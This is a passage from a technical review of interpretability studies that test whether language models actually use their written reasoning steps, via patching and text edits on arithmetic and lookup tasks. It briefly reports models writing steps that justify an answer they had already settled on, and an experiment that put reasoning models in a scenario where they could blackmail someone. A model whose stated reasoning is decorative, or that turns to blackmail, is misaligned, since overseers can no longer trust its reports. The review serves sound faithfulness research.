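The most likely cause is a change in how the researchers split the problems into training and test sets. In the first version, no two whole problems were identical, but the same sum could occur in both sets. Only 110 different additions and subtractions of two digits give a single-digit result, so with 10,000 training problems a probe would see each of them about 90 times. It could learn that the state after "2+3" goes with a 5. In the published version, no sum appears in both sets, and the researchers say they did this to stop the probes from memorising answers.

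Even 50.5% may overstate how often the model has computed B, because a linear probe can do some arithmetic itself. Suppose a hidden state holds the numbers $a$ and $b$ separately, and a probe gives each digit $k$ the score

$$2k(a+b) - k^2$$

For each digit $k$, the score $2k(a+b)-k^2$ is a linear function of $a$ and $b$. It equals $(a+b)^2-(k-(a+b))^2$, so it is highest when $k=a+b$. The probe would output the right sum even if the model had stored only the two numbers, and it would also work on sums it had never seen. Subtraction is harder because the probe also needs the sign. The opposite error is also possible, since a probe that had memorised its training sums would fail on new ones even if the model had computed the answer. The probing results alone therefore can't settle whether the model has B in advance.

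### Patching one equation at a time

To find out which states the model uses, the researchers patched hidden states from one Level 3 problem into another. Their example for the published version is:

| Part of the text | Source run | Receiving run |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A=1+B, B=2+4; A=? | A=2+B, B=1+3; A=? |
| Trace: copy of the question | A=1+B, B=2+4 | A=2+B, B=1+3 |
| Trace: sub-answer | B=6 | B=4 |
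| Trace: equation for A again | A=1+B | A=2+B |
| Trace: with the sub-answer put in | A=1+6 | A=2+4 |
| Final answer | A=7 | A=6 |

Each patch replaced the hidden states of all the tokens in one equation, across a block of four layers. The researchers fed the model the receiving run's text up to a chosen point and had it predict a single token. They counted the patch as successful if that token matched the source run's value, and repeated this for 2,000 problems and for every combination of equation and block.

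They took the idea of patching neighbouring layers together from Zhang and Nanda, who found that it typically produces a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects. Patching layers in blocks can therefore reveal effects that single-layer patches would miss, but it can also make a weak effect look more concentrated than it is.

The researchers report the success rates as heatmaps, and the pattern in Qwen2.5-7B is clear. In terms of the example, the model predicted three different tokens:

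| Predicted token | Earlier equation whose patch changed it | Patches with little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| the 4 in "B=4" | B=1+3 in the trace | B=1+3 in the question |
| the 4 in "A=2+4" | B=4 | B=1+3, in the question or the trace |
| the 6 in "A=6" | A=2+4 | either equation in the question |

A patch worked only if it covered the equation the model was writing or the most recent one that contained the information the model needed. The researchers call this a recency bias.

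The middle row is the best evidence that the model uses what it has written. When the patch covers only "B=4", 1+3 is intact in both the question and the trace, so the model could work out the old value from either. It still tends to write the source run's 6. The researchers conclude that it relies on the stored result instead of redoing the sum.

Patching the last full equation probably supplied only the numbers 1 and 6, which the model then added, rather than the source run's finished 7, because the probes couldn't reliably decode A until the model reached the final "A=". That would also fit Stolfo and colleagues' results, since "A=1+6, A=" is essentially a single sum with the answer missing.

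Patching the sum in the question had almost no effect on the written sub-answer in the Qwen models other than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a weak effect in the other families. Yet the probes read B from the question most accurately in the Qwen models. The other families apparently use the question's states more, even though B is harder to read from them, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model relies on the state being probed.

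### What the scoring misses

The definition of success probably accounts for some of the recency pattern for the final answer. Suppose the patch on "B=4" makes the model treat B as 6, and the model then adds the receiving run's own 2. It would answer 8, as a program would with the new value of B, but the researchers would record a failure because they count only 7 as a success. To produce 7, the patch has to bring in both the 1 and the 6, and only "A=1+6", the last equation before the answer, contains both. Neither equation in the question contains enough to produce 7 by itself, which may partly explain why patches there had so little effect.

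The researchers also recorded how often the answer stayed the same. An 8 would count as a change, but so would a wrong answer caused by damage from the patch. The predictions of the two 4s don't have this problem, because one equation contains everything the model needs to predict each 4, so they are better evidence than the final answer.

### Later copies of the same value

The weakness of forced decoding is that the fixed text can restate the old value. After a patch on "B=4", for example, the model still gets an unpatched "A=2+4", so it can take the 4 from there and answer 6. The published paper doesn't discuss this weakness.

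Patching "B=4" doesn't change the answer, but the middle row of the table shows that it does change what the model would have put in "A=2+4". If the model had been free to write its own continuation, it would probably have written "A=2+6" and then answered 8. An early step can thus have a large effect on the answer entirely through the later text, and forced decoding removes that effect. A failed patch on an early step shows only that the model doesn't read the earlier value when the text contains a newer copy.

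The question has the same disadvantage, since the trace starts by copying both of its equations. Under forced decoding, the model always has a more recent, unpatched copy of everything in the question. The weak effect of patching the question therefore doesn't mean that the question has little influence on the answer, since it determines what the model writes.

An experiment in the first version makes the difference visible. Kudo and colleagues used two questions that differed in one digit: the receiving run had B=2+4, with the answer 7, and the source run had B=2+3, with the answer 6. They patched Qwen2.5-7B at the last digit of the question's second equation and the semicolon after it, from layer 12 upwards, on 2,000 problems:

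| Patched tokens | Trace | Answer changes to the source run's value |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit and semicolon | The model writes its own | 100% |
| Last digit and semicolon | Forced, from the receiving run | 0% |
| "A=?" at the end of the question | The model writes its own | 0% |

The first two rows use the same patch, but it always changes the answer when the model writes the trace itself and never does when the trace is forced. An experimenter who ran only the forced version would have concluded that those tokens don't affect the answer.

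Kudo and colleagues took the 100% as evidence that the model computes B while reading the question and that this early result then shapes the trace. But the patch covers the digit that differs between the two questions, so it may have transferred the 3 itself rather than an already computed 5. The model would then have copied "B=2+3" into its trace and done the sum there. That explanation fits the published version, in which the model computes B only as it writes.

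Researchers could avoid the problem by letting the model write freely after the patch, ending the forced text before the value appears again, or patching every copy at once. *Thought Branches* (2025) deals with a similar problem in ordinary written reasoning, where a model may repeat a step after researchers have removed it. It resamples the rest of the trace until similar content no longer comes back, and only then measures the effect of the step's absence. The number of attempts measures how resilient the step is. The equivalent would be simple in a Level 3 trace, because the sub-answer appears in only two places.

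## Multi-hop lookup: replacing one stated step with another

In Kudo and colleagues' forced traces, a later copy of a value could hide the effect of patching an earlier one. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane avoid this problem by letting the model write the rest of its trace after the patch. Their task is multi-hop lookup, in which the model follows a chain of facts and each hop is a lookup from one entity to the next. The prompt contains all the facts, and every name is invented, so the model can't know the answer from its training.

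Here is a three-hop example with made-up names. The prompt contains these facts, mixed with irrelevant ones:

- The mentor of Velka is Dorim.
- The rival of Dorim is Sutek.
- The guard of Sutek is Plonar.

The model has to name the guard of the rival of Velka's mentor. It writes "Step 1: Dorim", "Step 2: Sutek", "Step 3: Plonar" and "Answer: Plonar".

For every hop, the researchers also wrote a counterfactual prompt that differs in one fact. Let $E_0$ be the starting entity and $r_k$ the relation at hop $k$, so that $E_k = r_k(E_{k-1})$ and the answer to an $h$-hop question is $E_h$. If the changed fact makes hop $k$ lead to $E'_k$, the answer should become

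$$a'_k = r_h(\dots r_{k+1}(E'_k)\dots)$$

The model can reach this answer only if the prompt says where the chain goes after $E'_k$. The researchers therefore included those extra facts in the original prompt as well:

| Changed step | New fact | Extra facts in both prompts | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mentor of Velka is Kelbo | The rival of Kelbo is Zanut; the guard of Zanut is Orbek | Orbek |
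| 2 | The rival of Dorim is Mirav | The guard of Mirav is Teskol | Teskol |
| 3 | The guard of Sutek is Fimsa | None needed | Fimsa |

The study has 50 questions for each length from two to six hops. The researchers kept only the runs in which the model gave the right answer in the requested format. That left 224 of 250 runs for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B.

### The patching procedure

To patch step 2 in the example, the researchers would do the following:

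1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and find the tokens where it writes "Mirav" in step 2.
2. Save the hidden states at those tokens after layer $L$.
3. Feed the model the original prompt and its original trace up to "Step 2: Sutek", and overwrite the states at "Sutek" after layer $L$ with the saved ones.
4. Let the model write the rest, always choosing the most likely token, and compare its answer with the predicted one.

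An answer of Teskol counts as a predicted flip, Plonar as no change, and any other answer as disruption. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane call the share of predicted flips the causally load-bearing rate.

The prompt still lists Sutek as Dorim's rival, so the model could recover the old chain from the prompt. If the patch works, the model will probably write "Step 3: Teskol" and then repeat that name as its answer.

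An invented name can have up to three tokens. When the old and new names differ in length, the researchers line up the ends of the names and drop the unmatched tokens, so some patches transfer only part of a name.

### How often the answer follows the patch

The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Intervention | Predicted flips |
|---|---|
| Patch on the stated step, layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch on the stated step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
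| Same states at a random place in the trace, layer 8 | 11.3% |
| Patch on the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the answer | 0% |
| Text edit of the stated step | 88.2% |

Of the 851 interventions that patched stated steps, at most 19% caused disruption at any layer. The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, which suggests that later tokens have finished reading the stated name by then.

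The patch on the underlying fact changes the states at "Sutek" in the prompt, and the model then writes its whole trace again. The researchers treat the resulting 83% as the most that a patch could achieve and report that patching stated steps reaches about 96% of it. But 76.9% is about 93% of 83%, and even the higher figure from layer 4 comes to 94%.

A flip to Teskol could also occur because the patch carried over the source run's finished answer, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation. The flip rate is slightly higher at layer 4 than at layer 8, and a layer 4 state should contain little more than the name just written.

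Another control used a name that came from a different question and appeared nowhere in the current prompt. The model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases, so most patches don't work by copying a name directly into the answer.

For the last step, however, the model only has to copy the answer, because "Step 3: Plonar" already states it. The 250 questions have only 750 steps before the last ones, so the 851 interventions must include some last steps, possibly as many as 224. A flip on a last step is much weaker evidence of step-by-step reasoning than a flip on step 1, where the model still has to make two lookups. The paper doesn't report results for last steps and earlier steps separately.

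### Do text edits overstate the effect?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the text of the same steps. In the example, they would change "Sutek" to "Mirav", delete everything after it and let the model continue. This produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. For the 851 cases with both interventions, they report that 111 flipped only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch. The remaining two numbers follow from the 76.9% rate:

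| | Patch flips the answer | Patch doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit flips the answer | 640 | 111 |
| Text edit doesn't | 14 | 86 |

The difference of 97 cases is 11.4 percentage points. If both interventions were equally effective, the 125 cases in which they disagree would split about evenly, so chance can't explain the gap.

The researchers conclude that text edits overstate how often a stated step drives the answer. They suggest that after a text edit, the model may just be re-reading a transcript that now contradicts the prompt. If so, patching gives the more accurate figure, and scores from text edits are upper bounds.

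The same numbers also support the opposite interpretation, that the patch understates the effect. The paper doesn't consider this possibility. A patch at layer 8 leaves the keys and values in the first eight layers unchanged, so later tokens can still read "Sutek" there, whereas a text edit removes the old name from that position in every layer.

A text edit is much like a patch at layer 0, so all the results fall on one curve: 88.2% at layer 0, 78.3% at layer 4, 76.9% at layer 8 and no effect by layer 20. The researchers say the effect disappears because later tokens have already received the step's information at lower layers. This could also explain the 11-point drop from layer 0 to layer 8, in which case the drop comes from the patching method and not from steps that the model doesn't use.

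The supposed ceiling of 83% is probably a limit on what a patch at one layer can do. It can't be the limit on how often the model follows a changed step, because text edits exceed it by five points.

The best evidence for the researchers' interpretation is that the gap falls from 20.2 points at two hops to 6.6 at six, while the load-bearing rate stays between 75% and 79%. Perhaps the model can solve a two-hop question directly from the prompt, and this second route determines the answer after a patch but not after a text edit. Unchanged keys and values would not obviously produce this pattern. However, the mix of steps also changes with chain length, since last steps make up half of all steps at two hops and only a sixth at six.

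Replacing the states at "Sutek" in every layer at once, using only names of equal length, could decide between the two interpretations. Later tokens could then no longer get the old name from that position, and the new states would come from a prompt in which "Mirav" is correct. If the rate rose to about 88%, the lower layers were responsible for the missing flips. If it stayed near 77%, the contradiction with the prompt must make text edits more effective. Without that experiment, 77% to 88% is a reasonable range for the rate in Qwen3-4B on this task.

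### Longer chains and harder problems

Qwen3-1.7B had a load-bearing rate of 54.8% at its best middle layer, while text edits worked in 67.6% of cases. These figures differ by 12.8 points, but the paper reports a gap of 9.9, which may be due to matching by item. The model's load-bearing rate fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six, which the researchers interpret as a sign that its stated steps become decorative on harder questions.

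Much of the fall probably has a simpler cause, which is that the model makes mistakes in the lookups after the changed step. Text edits beat patches by 9 to 19 points across these lengths, so at six hops they led to the predicted answer at most 49% of the time, even though the new name was in the text. After a change to step 1 of six, the model has to get five more lookups right, and a mistake in any of them counts against the changed step. This model failed more than half of the original questions or got their format wrong, so such mistakes must be common.

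The share of patches that fall on a last step also affects the overall rate. Suppose that every patch on a last step worked, along with 37% of the others. The overall rate would then be about 68% at two hops and 47% at six, even if the model used its earlier steps equally often in both. The changing share of last steps could therefore explain only about half of the fall to 29.7%.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports the opposite trend for text edits. Its authors, Jia and Mu, altered one step in traces by Gemma-2-9B that had originally led to the right answer. They then counted how often the new answer was wrong:

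| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Wrong answers after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

When the researchers changed only numbers or operators, the rate still rose from 3.9% on grade-school mathematics to 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from the hard set, so differences in the kind of edit don't explain the trend.

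The two trends conflict less than they seem to, because the studies score mistakes differently. An edit can disrupt a model's reasoning so that it gives a wrong answer other than the one the edit predicts. Jia and Mu count that answer as evidence that the edited step mattered, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count it as a failure to reach the predicted answer. Such disruption is more common on hard problems, which raises Jia and Mu's score and lowers Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's. Jia and Mu also found that wrong answers came with more reuse of the altered wording, so disruption does not fully explain their result.

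### Several routes to the same word

Research on simpler logical chains suggests why some patches fail. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 7B solved examples and then questions about invented creatures. For example, they told the model that lempuses are tumpuses, that tumpuses are bright and that Max is a lempus, then asked whether Max is bright. The model wrote out the chain, including the intermediate conclusion "Max is a tumpus".

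The researchers divided each trace into ten small tasks, such as choosing the next fact, copying it or combining two facts. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which read earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers used activation patching to rank the model's 1,024 heads by importance, then found the heads that write the next word and followed information back from them. All the heads that write the next word were at about layer 16 or later, in a network of 32 layers.

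Different attention heads collected the same answer word from different places. When the model is about to write "tumpus", it can get the word from the trace, where it has just copied "Lempuses are tumpuses", or from the same sentence in the question. Some heads took it from the solved examples, where the word had a different role. In tasks that combine two facts, the heads used the trace, while for most of the copying they used the question.

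If Qwen3-4B has similar routes, a patch on "Step 2: Sutek" has to compete with the unpatched fact in the prompt. But Dutta and colleagues identified these sources by checking which tokens the heads attend to. They didn't block the sources one at a time, so we can't tell from their results how much each route contributes to the written word.

### Tracing an answer back through ordinary prose

Everyday questions have no numbered steps, so researchers must first find out which words matter. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, did this by working backwards from the answer. One of their questions is whether Harry Potter can book a flight. Gemma2-9B writes that he is a fictional character, that fictional characters can't book flights, and that he therefore can't book one, so the answer is no.

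To trace a word, the researchers patched in the outputs of attention heads from a slightly reworded prompt and kept the five heads that affected the word most. They then repeated the procedure on the two earlier tokens that those heads attended to most. The path led from "no" to "cannot", then to "Thus", then to "fictional", and finally to "Harry Potter" and the end of the question. Disabling the ten most important heads for the fact or the answer lowered the probability of the correct word by 30% to 60%, compared with at most 2% for ten random heads.

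The stop at "Thus" is the most surprising part of the path. The logit lens showed that hidden states at this word already favoured the correct answer in layers 30 to 34 of 42. The signal had nearly vanished by the last layer, where the model has to predict the next word. So the model had largely settled the answer before it wrote "cannot", and stored it at a word that does not itself indicate the answer. An experiment that patched only the words of the conclusion could miss this.

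The method can make the path look simpler than it is, because it follows only two tokens at each stage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may overlook weaker connections.

They also changed a stated fact by editing the model's hidden state. Of the 167 questions that Gemma2-9B got wrong in one dataset, 74% involved a wrong or irrelevant fact. For example, when asked whether Persephone would be a good consultant to a landscape architect, the model recalled her as goddess of the underworld and answered no. The researchers shifted the hidden state towards the concept of nature at the point where the model selects the fact, which made "spring" more likely. Interventions of this kind corrected 93% of the failures.

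This resembles replacing one step with another, but the evidence is weaker than in the lookup task. The answers are yes or no, so anything that changes a wrong answer makes it right. The 93% therefore doesn't show whether the answers flipped for the predicted reason or because of disruption.

### Editing checklists, queries and program traces

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested 12 models on more practical tasks. They edited text rather than hidden states, and chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into an answer, so every edit has a predicted result. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true. If the researchers change one item from true to false, a grade of 7 should become 6.

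In another task, the model predicts the output of a short program after listing the value of each variable. One program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. With an input of 3, the trace contains $y=4$ and the output is 8. If the trace is edited to $y=7$, the output should be 14.

The edits came in two kinds. If the model's own steps were correct, the researchers introduced an error, and if they were wrong, they corrected them. For Qwen3-4B, the model in the lookup experiment, the results were:

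| Task | Edited steps | Answer fits the model's own steps | Answer fits the edited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist | 92% | 74% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 84% | 78% |
| Checking claims against a table | Database-style query | 29% | 59% |
| Predicting a program's output | Values of variables | 48% | 22% |

The same model followed text edits in 88.2% of lookup cases, so a score from one task says little about another.

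The format may explain part of the difference. In the lookup task, the model can write out the remaining steps after an edit. Somov and colleagues put the edited steps directly before "Final Answer:" or its equivalent, so the model has to answer without writing any more steps.

The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 followed edited program traces less often than the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The share of answers that fit the edited trace fell from 26% to 17%, while the share that fit the model's own trace rose from 26% to 74%. A larger model can presumably run a short program internally, without the written values. Agreement between a trace and an answer is therefore poor evidence that the model used the trace.

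The models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Somov and colleagues conclude that disrupting an answer is easier than repairing one. But they could correct steps only where a model had got them wrong, and those problems are probably harder, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the edit's direction from that of problem difficulty.

When the researchers made eight models pass their steps to an external tool that calculated the answer, the gap between original and edited steps mostly fell below 3 points. They attribute much of the gap without the tool to the difficulty of applying the rule internally. With the tool, the model only has to copy the edited steps into a request, and the tool ensures that the answer follows from them. The result shows that using a tool is a good way to make a system's answers depend on its stated steps, but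 it is weak evidence about how the model would have used those steps itself.

Training can also make a model rely more on its steps, though not on every task. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to prefer responses that follow an edit. In chemistry, the share of cases in which its answer fitted the steps both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 73%. On factual claims, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the share of cases in which the answer fitted the steps both times fell from 31% to 29%.

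## Three-digit addition: when the intervention changes how the model computes

In Qwen3-4B's lookups, text edits changed the answer more often than patches did. Kang and colleagues found the reverse in a model that adds three-digit numbers. Changing a number in the text usually doesn't affect the model's result, but the result changes to match when they make the same edit in the middle layers. They argue that the model detects the edited number and gets its result another way. If so, text edits understate how much the model normally relies on its trace.

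The model is GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 with downloadable weights. When told to add stepwise, it usually splits the second number into hundreds, tens and units and adds them one at a time. The researchers turned this habit into 256 traces with identical wording and different numbers. For 111+435, the working is:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Breakdown | 111+435 = 111+400+30+5 |
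| Summation 1 | 111+400=511 |
| Summation 2 | 511+30=541 |
| Summation 3 | 541+5=546 |
| Final 1 | So the sum is 546 |
| Final 2 | Output only "546" |

Each partial sum therefore appears twice in a row, as the result of one addition and the start of the next.

### Editing one number in the text

In the first experiment, the researchers changed one number that a step depends on and recorded which number the model gave next. The replacement came from a problem with a different hundreds digit, such as 111+535. In Summation 2, for example, "511+30" became "611+30", so the correct sum was 641 instead of 541.

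On average, the model gave the number implied by the edit only 39.3% of the time, and only 21.1% of the time in Summation 2. Even in Final 1, where it only needs to copy the total from the line above, it followed the edit about half the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other half, the model had already determined its answer independently of the trace.

The model could instead have redone 541+5, which still appears just before the edited total, but the paper's appendix makes this less likely. When the researchers edited a partial sum, the model copied the wrong number into the next addition every time, although it could have redone that sum just as easily. Unlike the partial sums, 546 is the answer to the question, so the model probably also gets it from another source.

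The appendix also shows what happens in Summation 2 when the edit covers more of the text:

| Edited text | Next number follows the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Second 511 and the sum 111+400 | 52.7% |
| Both copies of 511 | 100% |

Editing both copies puts the false statement "111+400=611" in the trace, and the model still continues with 641 every time. So an arithmetic error alone doesn't stop the model from using a number. The edit fails mainly when the two copies differ.

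When the researchers edited everything before the second 511, from the breakdown onwards, the answer followed the edit only 19.5% of the time, about as often as when they edited the second 511 alone. The question was the only part that both edits left unchanged. Kang and colleagues infer that the model breaks the tie by working out the right partial sum from the question, which seems correct.

The answer to the user follows the same rule. When the researchers edited only the last copy of the total, the model always gave the original answer, but when they edited the last two copies, it gave the new one 99.2% of the time. In a related result from *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that removing only the final answer statement from worked solutions made Qwen2.5-3B about 19 times less sensitive to corruption at the end of the trace. Edits near the end may therefore mainly test which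 stated answer the model copies.

### What the model writes after an edit

In the second experiment, the model continued freely after the edit. The researchers made edits at 12 positions in each of the 256 traces and sorted the 3,072 continuations into four categories. They labelled 60 by hand and used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to label all of them:

| Category | Example | By hand | By Claude |
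|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | After "112+100=812", the model writes "Wait" and changes the result to 212 | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | After "352+70=822", it adds 5 and answers 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | For 252+175, after "252+500", it subtracts 325 and answers 427 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | For 148+753, after "148+700=548", it works its way to 601 but then gives the sum as 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

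The hand-labelled cases come from only five additions, so those percentages are rough. The researchers also adjusted Claude's instructions until it agreed with them on 57 of the 60, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

Kang and colleagues treat correction and follow-through as signs that the model reasons with its trace, and recovery and override as signs that it justifies an answer it already has. The override example supports this, because no written step leads from 601 to 901. The recovery example doesn't, because 500−325 is 175, so the model only had to make the parts add up to the second number in the question, which it could do without knowing the total.

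Corrections are the hardest to interpret because the model may have checked the step, or it may have detected that the edited number didn't lead to a total it had already encoded. Either way, a model that finds and fixes an error has read its trace. This is a problem for the common practice of counting a right final answer as evidence that the model ignores its trace, which would give this model the same score as one that never used the trace.

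Error correction also weakens edits to ordinary prose. *Thought Branches* tested reasoning models in an invented scenario where they could blackmail someone, and inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as an expression of doubt. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the next part of the trace in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced at that point. The model's own sentences also had much larger effects on the final decision. The researchers suggest that a model often ignores or overwrites text it would not have written. That is a good reason to use the model's own alternatives where possible, but in "511+30" the only number it would plausibly write is the correct one.

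### Patching one layer at a time

The third experiment changed the hidden state of the same number in Summation 2 without changing the text. The researchers took the hidden state at 611 from a trace for 111+535, where 611 is correct, and placed it at the second 511 in the trace for 111+435. They did this separately at each layer.

Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced 641. Earlier and later patches mostly left the result at 541. The late failures are expected from the lookup task. The early failures are more surprising, since an early patch should carry the number 611 just as well as one in a middle layer.

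In Kang and colleagues' explanation, the layers above an early patch can still attend to the first 511 from that position and detect that the two numbers disagree. If they store this conflict in the hidden state, later tokens can give the patched number less weight. A patch in a middle layer comes after this comparison and replaces the whole state with one from a run in which the numbers agreed, removing any record of a conflict.

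Alternatively, errors might be detected at later tokens from the lower-layer states, which still contain the original 511 after a middle-layer patch. To test this, the researchers replaced the states in every layer up to a chosen one. The results hardly changed, so it is more likely that the state itself records the conflict.

But by the middle layers, the source state may also contain the finished 641, or the 535 from the source run's question. The design can't rule this out, because 641 is also the next number in the source run. With a source run for 111+555 instead, which contains "611+50=661", the patched model would answer 641 if it used the 611 and 661 if it received a finished result.

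A similar pattern appeared in a few other steps, though it was mostly weaker there. It also appeared in Final 1 when GPT-OSS-20B had no special instructions.

### Freezing the attention pattern

The fourth experiment examines which tokens the model attends to after an edit. An edit can change the attention pattern, the full set of weights that tokens assign to earlier ones. Kang and colleagues prevented this by imposing weights saved from other runs.

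They saved attention patterns from 20 additional problems, once with an intact trace and once with an edited one. They then edited the second 511 in the text of the original 256 problems and forced the model to use each saved pattern in turn. Patterns can be reused across problems because the traces are worded identically, so each position has the same role in every problem.

| Attention during the edited run | Next number follows the edit |
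|---|---|
| Computed normally | 21.1% |
| Frozen to patterns from edited runs | 14.7% |
| Frozen to patterns from intact runs | 73.3% |

The patterns from edited runs are an important control because they also come from different problems. If weights from a different problem were enough to make the model follow the edit, these patterns should have done so too, but only the patterns from intact traces did.

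The results for other steps are less clear. Patterns from intact runs generally raised the rate, but in Final 1 patterns from both intact and edited runs lowered it. In Summation 1, patterns from edited runs often made the model produce numbers that matched neither the original result nor the predicted one. The researchers suspect that freezing damages the model's computation because the imposed weights don't suit the information at each position.

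### Does the test alter what it measures?

The argument has three premises:

1. Early layers detect that an edited number conflicts with the rest of the text.
2. Attention then moves away from that number.
3. In an intact trace, where there is no conflict, the model would have used it.

If all three are true, an edit can make a step look unimportant even though the model normally relies on it.

Independent evidence suggests that models can detect such conflicts fairly early. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four small models short solutions with statements such as "5+8=13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" and asked whether they were valid. The models relied heavily on attention heads in the lower to middle layers that compare the written numbers. These heads act before the model has fully computed the sum, which mostly happens in higher layers. A model like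 this could detect that 511 and 611 differ without detecting that 111+400 isn't 611, which is how GPT-OSS-20B behaved.

The evidence that GPT-OSS-20B internally records the conflict is weaker. Kang and colleagues used what they call a "doubt" vector, a direction in the hidden states that makes a model more likely to backtrack. Subtracting it from the layer 12 state at the edited number raised the rate at which the model followed the edit from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random vectors had no meaningful effect. This doesn't show that edits normally increase doubt, and the average difference between edited and intact states was small and almost unrelated to the doubt direction. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

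The frozen patterns are better evidence that attention changes. Imposing the attention weights from intact runs raised the rate from 21.1% to 73.3%. This would have made little difference if the weights were the same with and without an edit, so an edit must change where the model reads from, at least in Summation 2. Without this result, a simpler explanation would be enough, in which the model always combines the two copies of 511 with what it gets from the question, and the unedited sources outweigh an edit to one copy.

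The premise about intact traces is the hardest to test, because every source in an intact trace contains the same number. The 73.3% result suggests that the model normally reads mostly from the copy next to "+30". This result may overstate that copy's importance, since freezing attention also prevents the model from reading more from other sources when the numbers conflict.

Another objection is that the sums are too easy. When the researchers didn't ask for steps, GPT-OSS-20B answered with no meaningful working. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) also decoded the correct result of three-digit additions from hidden states even when the model's answer was wrong. A model that can add the numbers internally doesn't need the trace, which would explain why Final 1 follows an edit only half the time. But it doesn't explain why the model always follows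 an edit to both copies of 511 while the question is unchanged, so the internal sum seems to matter mainly when the written numbers disagree.

The objection limits how far the result applies. If the model couldn't solve a problem internally, it would have less to fall back on after an edit. Kang and colleagues expect the same side effects on harder problems, because each step would still be easy, but they tested only addition. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and in GPT-OSS-20B with other instructions, most steps followed a text edit either nearly always or hardly ever.

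### How this compares with self-repair

Interpretability researchers already knew that networks can compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the right word. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored most of the lost score. Such repair is often incomplete, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads.

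Backup components can be hard to find in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone hardly distinguished the backups from other heads, scoring 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers first removed the main heads and then ranked the others by how much the effect of removing each one grew, the score was 0.94.

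Kang and colleagues see two differences between self-repair and their results. First, self-repair preserves the model's output by equivalent means, whereas an edited trace can make the model stop using a step it appears to rely on. Second, a single wrong number is enough to cause the switch in their experiments, without removing any component.

It is debatable whether either case involves a switch at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is something the intact model does all the time. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the signal for the verdict. They then changed this signal gradually instead of deleting it. For most of the later units they studied, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

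$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ opposes the signal even in the intact model. This opposition weakens as the signal weakens, which looks like repair if measurements are taken only before and after a deletion. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal. The study covers only one-word verdicts, so it doesn't show that written reasoning works like this.

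In the addition experiments, the edit may not change GPT-OSS-20B's procedure. Attention weights always depend on the text, so the model may have a single procedure that uses a number when its copies agree and otherwise relies on the question. An edit would then trigger a part of that procedure that intact traces don't use. Researchers could test this by mixing the hidden states of 511 and 611 in different proportions. A sudden jump in the model's reliance on other sources would suggest error detection with a threshold, while a gradual change would suggest continuous weighting. Either way, editing one of two copies is a poor measure of how the model uses that number in an intact trace.

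### Patching stated answers in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, patched reasoning tokens in three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They used pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They padded the traces to equal length and inserted the same phrase near the end of each, so that the number in that phrase was always at the same position.

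Replacing the hidden state at this number moved the normalised logit difference up to about halfway (0.5) from one answer to the other. Zhang and colleagues call this highly effective, but if the two original runs favour their answers equally strongly, 0.5 means the model favours neither answer. That is still a large effect for one token, since the rest of the trace supported the old answer.

The effect of patching the number faded in the later layers. At about the same depth, patches on the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect, so the models seem to move the information to those tokens in their middle layers. The effect was also stronger when the phrase used the same formatting as the final answer, and the researchers think this match may have triggered a copying mechanism. Because the patched token already contains the answer, the experiment shows that the models read an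 answer from their traces, but not that they use the steps leading up to it.

### Patching the answer in a solution the model grades

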